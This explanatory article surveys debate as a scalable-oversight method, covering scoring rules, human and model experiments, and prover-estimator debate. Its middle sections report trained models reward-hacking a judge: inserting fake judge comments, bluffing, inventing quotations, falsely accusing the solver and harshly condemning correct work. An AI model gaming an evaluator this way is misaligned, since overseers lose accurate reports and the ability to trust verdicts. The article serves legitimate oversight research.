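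In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters are asked where the user should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of dispute until they reach a point that the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't hear every argument about both places.

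### What the judge and the debaters earn

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in every role. The debaters read a short science fiction story that the judge couldn't see. One defended the right answer to a question about it and the other defended a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either continued or stopped. The judge's score was

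log₂(final probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

The judge's rule is strictly proper because its first term is the log score in different units and the penalty for continuing doesn't depend on the stated probability.

Each debater's score was

log₂(final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer).

This formula depends on the judge's final opinion, not on the truth or the debater's belief. If the judge ends at 80% for an answer, the debater defending it scores −0.32 whether the answer is right or wrong. The debater speaks to change the judge's opinion, so the most persuasive speech scores highest.

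The logarithm also gives debaters a reason to keep the judge undecided. A debater scores −1 if the judge ends at 50%, but averages −1.74 if the judge is equally likely to end at 90% or 10%, even though the judge's average probability is 50% in both cases.

A debater therefore has a reason to be honest only if the opponent can lower its reward for being dishonest. Suppose the judge gives a debater's answer a 60% probability if the debater states a doubtful point modestly. If the debater exaggerates the point, the judge gives the answer 80% when the opponent misses the exaggeration and 20% when the opponent exposes it. If the reward is the judge's probability, exaggerating increases the debater's reward on average as long as the opponent exposes less than a third of such claims. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, exaggerating does so only if the opponent exposes less than about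 21%.

### When an opponent makes honesty pay

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They describe the claim as an empirical one, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Counting primes shows how refutation could work. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime, even if the judge couldn't count all the others. But the opponent must know which half contains the error in each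 round.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested only the selective use of true evidence.

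In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey analyse a similar game mathematically. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then reveals a fixed number of true facts. The judge updates correctly on those facts but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically. Each debater's reward is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, this reward depends on the judge's belief and not directly on the truth.

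Debate provably leads to the true answer if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact without the other's help. With one turn too few, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if three bolts are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. All three are sound, but each debater can reveal only two facts. The debater arguing that the bridge is safe shows two sound bolts, and the other shows something irrelevant. The judge ends at 50%, so both debaters do best to answer 50%, although the bridge is safe. If the judge had initially given each bolt a 10% chance, the debaters' best answer would be 10%.

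A limit on the number of arguments also favours a side with a few strong points over one with many weak ones. Suppose the evidence consists of independent facts, and the judge adds up their strengths in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Two facts of strength 1 count against a claim, and ten facts of strength 0.5 count for it. A judge who starts from even odds and hears all the evidence reaches a log-odds of 3, or a 95% probability that the claim is true. If each debater can present only two facts, the judge reaches −1, or 27%.

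A dishonest debater can also stall by raising alarming problems that have obscure but complete explanations. The honest debater has to spend a turn explaining each one, and enough of them can use up the whole debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result depends heavily on who speaks last. If it does, the debate is probably far from the truth.

Irving and colleagues propose two ways to make room for honest uncertainty, one of which is for the judge to reward a debater for saying that nobody can answer the question, provided that the debater successfully defends this claim. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every hard question by pleading ignorance. Irving and colleagues add that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if debaters did so too rarely.

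They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. The opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. An understated point would be safe from attack but would persuade the judge less, so a debater would have some reason to avoid both errors. They warn that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

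### People and untrained models as debaters

Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with an adviser. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The judges' probabilities were also better calibrated after debates, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11, compared with 0.17 after sessions with a single adviser. But when judges were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Their average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for sessions with an adviser. A judge who stated 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so by this measure judges with a single adviser did worse than if they had heard no arguments.

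Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 was the debater or adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after talking to an adviser. GPT-4 supplied less useful evidence than people did and often failed to answer its opponent's arguments. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had left out important evidence.

A debater that can't tell when it is losing also gives unreliable information about its own position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten language models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although only one side can win a debate. In 61.7% of debates, both models' final estimates were above 75%.

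If both debaters state 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36, whichever wins. Stating 50% would give them a better score, 0.25. Differences in ability don't explain the overconfidence, because it also appeared when models debated copies of themselves, with average confidence rising from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence began at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. The models had no training on these forecasts, so the experiment shows the habits they already had rather than the effects of debate rewards.

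The judge may be overconfident too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wanted to use a language model's confidence as the debaters' reward, but found that GPT-4 Turbo's stated probabilities were poorly calibrated and too high. The model also sided with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. They fine-tuned the model on human judgements of earlier debates, and got the best calibration by reading the probabilities of the tokens for the debaters' names rather than the confidence the model wrote down.

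One study used a judge to train Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the reward didn't depend on which answers were correct. Training advisers the same way, but without an opponent, made them more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the advisers quoted fewer and repeated themselves more.

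Letting debaters refute each other, which Irving and colleagues rely on, seemed to help the judge only a little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, averaged over stages of training, and 75% of the time when it read two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. With one adviser, it was right 68% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading arguments for both answers. The debaters were small models, and stronger ones might make better use of the chance to reply.

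### Training a solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with full reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

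In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of "correct" votes. This reward kept rising during training, but the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also tracked correctness less and less well.

The solver had learned to exploit the judge. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if by the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

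In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that. A solver rewarded using the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

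The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Kenton and colleagues combined four debate runs with different critic settings and compared them with three baseline runs. They acknowledge that treating several answers to the same problem as independent makes their statistics overstate certainty. Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, and slower training could by itself delay exploitation. However, the debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and no collapse followed.

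The critic's reward still encouraged bluffing. If a critic is 90% sure that a solution is right and says so, it may lose all eight votes and earn nothing. If it quibbles instead and wins one vote, it earns 0.125. Kenton and colleagues usually prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. They also tried prompting it to present the strongest case against the solution, and training produced the same behaviour with either prompt.

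Without a length limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, but the replies used capital letters and accusations. Training improved the answers in this experiment, but it also taught both players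 to argue dishonestly or aggressively.

A separate experiment suggests that the critic could detect more than it could convey to the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

The judge voted only on whether the final answer was correct, so even a perfect judge would have graded answers as right or wrong, with no reward for expressing uncertainty. In preliminary experiments, allowing draws gave results similar to the baseline or worse.

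In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models in similar debates and got less favourable results. They used Qwen3 30B as both solver and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than with the judge alone. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it often agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

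The solver could still improve because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a right solution gets a higher reward on average, even though the judge rejects most solutions of both kinds. A developer who cares only about the solver might accept this, but a user who relies on the critic's assessment or the judge's verdict could not.

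Wells and colleagues blame the critic's lack of incentive to be honest and its advantage in speaking last. The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so speaking order can't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, which left less to learn. Their own word limits probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about which method is better, because they showed results from a single random seed and had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline's.

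It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and selecting for success in the debate. With only a judge, this selection made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, while selecting the best critiques brought only small gains that weren't statistically significant. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic not trained alongside the solver did no better than the baseline.

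The evidence on replies is also mixed. Gould and colleagues found that a reply from the solver raised accuracy further. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found no benefit from replies in tests without training, and Kenton and colleagues found a benefit only with their weakened judge.

### Errors that nobody can find

An opponent can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which.

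In the original form of debate, the honest debater has to choose one of its opponent's claims to challenge. If it doesn't know which claim is flawed, it will probably choose a true one and lose, even though its view of the main question is correct. The dishonest debater can win this way without knowing where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent report uncertainty instead. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one. The two players are a *prover*, which makes the argument, and an *estimator*, which states probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

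1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the players repeat the process with it.
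5. When a claim is simple enough, human judgement settles it.

### A bet on the direction of the error

Let q be the estimator's stated probability for the last claim, and let y be 1 if human judgement finds it true and 0 if not. The prover sets d to 1 if it thinks q is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The prover then receives

d × (y − q),

and the estimator loses the same amount. If the claim has probability p of being true, the prover's average gain is d × (p − q). A prover that knows p chooses the sign that makes this positive, so the estimator loses the size of its error, |p − q|. When the true probability is 70%, stating 90% loses 0.2 on average, as does stating 50%. Stating 70% loses nothing, so honesty is best.

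This looks like the improper linear rule from the first section, which penalises the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, but here the prover must choose a direction before it knows the outcome. If it could choose afterwards, it would always win |y − q|, and the estimator would do best to state 100%. The table shows the estimator's average loss when p is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Prover knows p | Prover bets the right way 75% of the time | Prover can't detect the error | Prover bets after seeing the outcome |
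|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |

The incentive to be honest therefore depends on the prover. If the prover is no better than chance at telling whether an estimate is too high or too low, an honest report scores the same as any other. If the prover is mistaken, the estimator can gain by being dishonest. Suppose the prover puts the probability at 50% when it is really 70%. If the estimator states 51%, the prover bets that this is too high, and the estimator gains 0.19 on average. It would gain nothing by honestly stating 70%. A prover that kept losing such bets should eventually learn to bet differently.

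The prover also receives a smaller reward at the start, which on average is proportional to the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer. This reward is deducted from the estimator's, so the estimator has a reason to understate that probability. In a debate with no subclaims, suppose the deduction is a quarter of the stated probability. Lowering an honest 70% to 60% saves the estimator 0.025 but loses 0.1 to an informed prover. The estimator therefore gains on average by over-hedging if the prover correctly identifies the direction of errors less than 62.5% of the time.

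In earlier rounds, nobody has checked the facts, so the bet tests whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a claim 90% but then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 70% for the claim. A prover that bet "too high" wins 0.2 on average, before any adjustment for the round.

This solves the problem of the hidden flaw, because the estimator can reject an argument without finding the flaw. Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can find it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but also states that exactly one is false, so the main claim has no chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero.

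### Arguments that depend on every step

The same probabilities can also make a correct argument look wrong. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim requires every one of them. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. A prover that knows they are all true wins only 0.1 by betting on one of them, even though the estimator has given the true main claim zero probability. If the prover splits that subclaim into ten more, the estimator can divide the 10% chance of error among them and give each 99%, so the prover wins just 0.01. After a third split, it wins 0.001.

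Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. The argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

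An argument that combines many pieces of evidence can be more stable. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. This majority would disappear only if a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If the wrong studies are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An estimator that entirely rejected the conclusion would have to understate the reliability of some favourable study by at least 25 percentage points, which gives the prover a much better bet.

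The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so a prover that has lost early bets can recover by exposing the estimator later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a set amount on average, whatever the estimator does, if it has the correct answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove, without requiring stability, that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, though an honest estimator can still defend itself against a flawed one.

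The proof leaves practical difficulties. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, the guaranteed amount is 1/256, while the final bet alone can win or lose almost 1. Training would need many debates to detect such a small difference. The computation the proof allows the estimator also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each split, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion.

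The results are theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They also leave open how to handle systematic errors in the human judgement that settles the last claim. If people would wrongly accept a false claim 80% of the time, and the prover knows it, the estimator does best by stating 80%.
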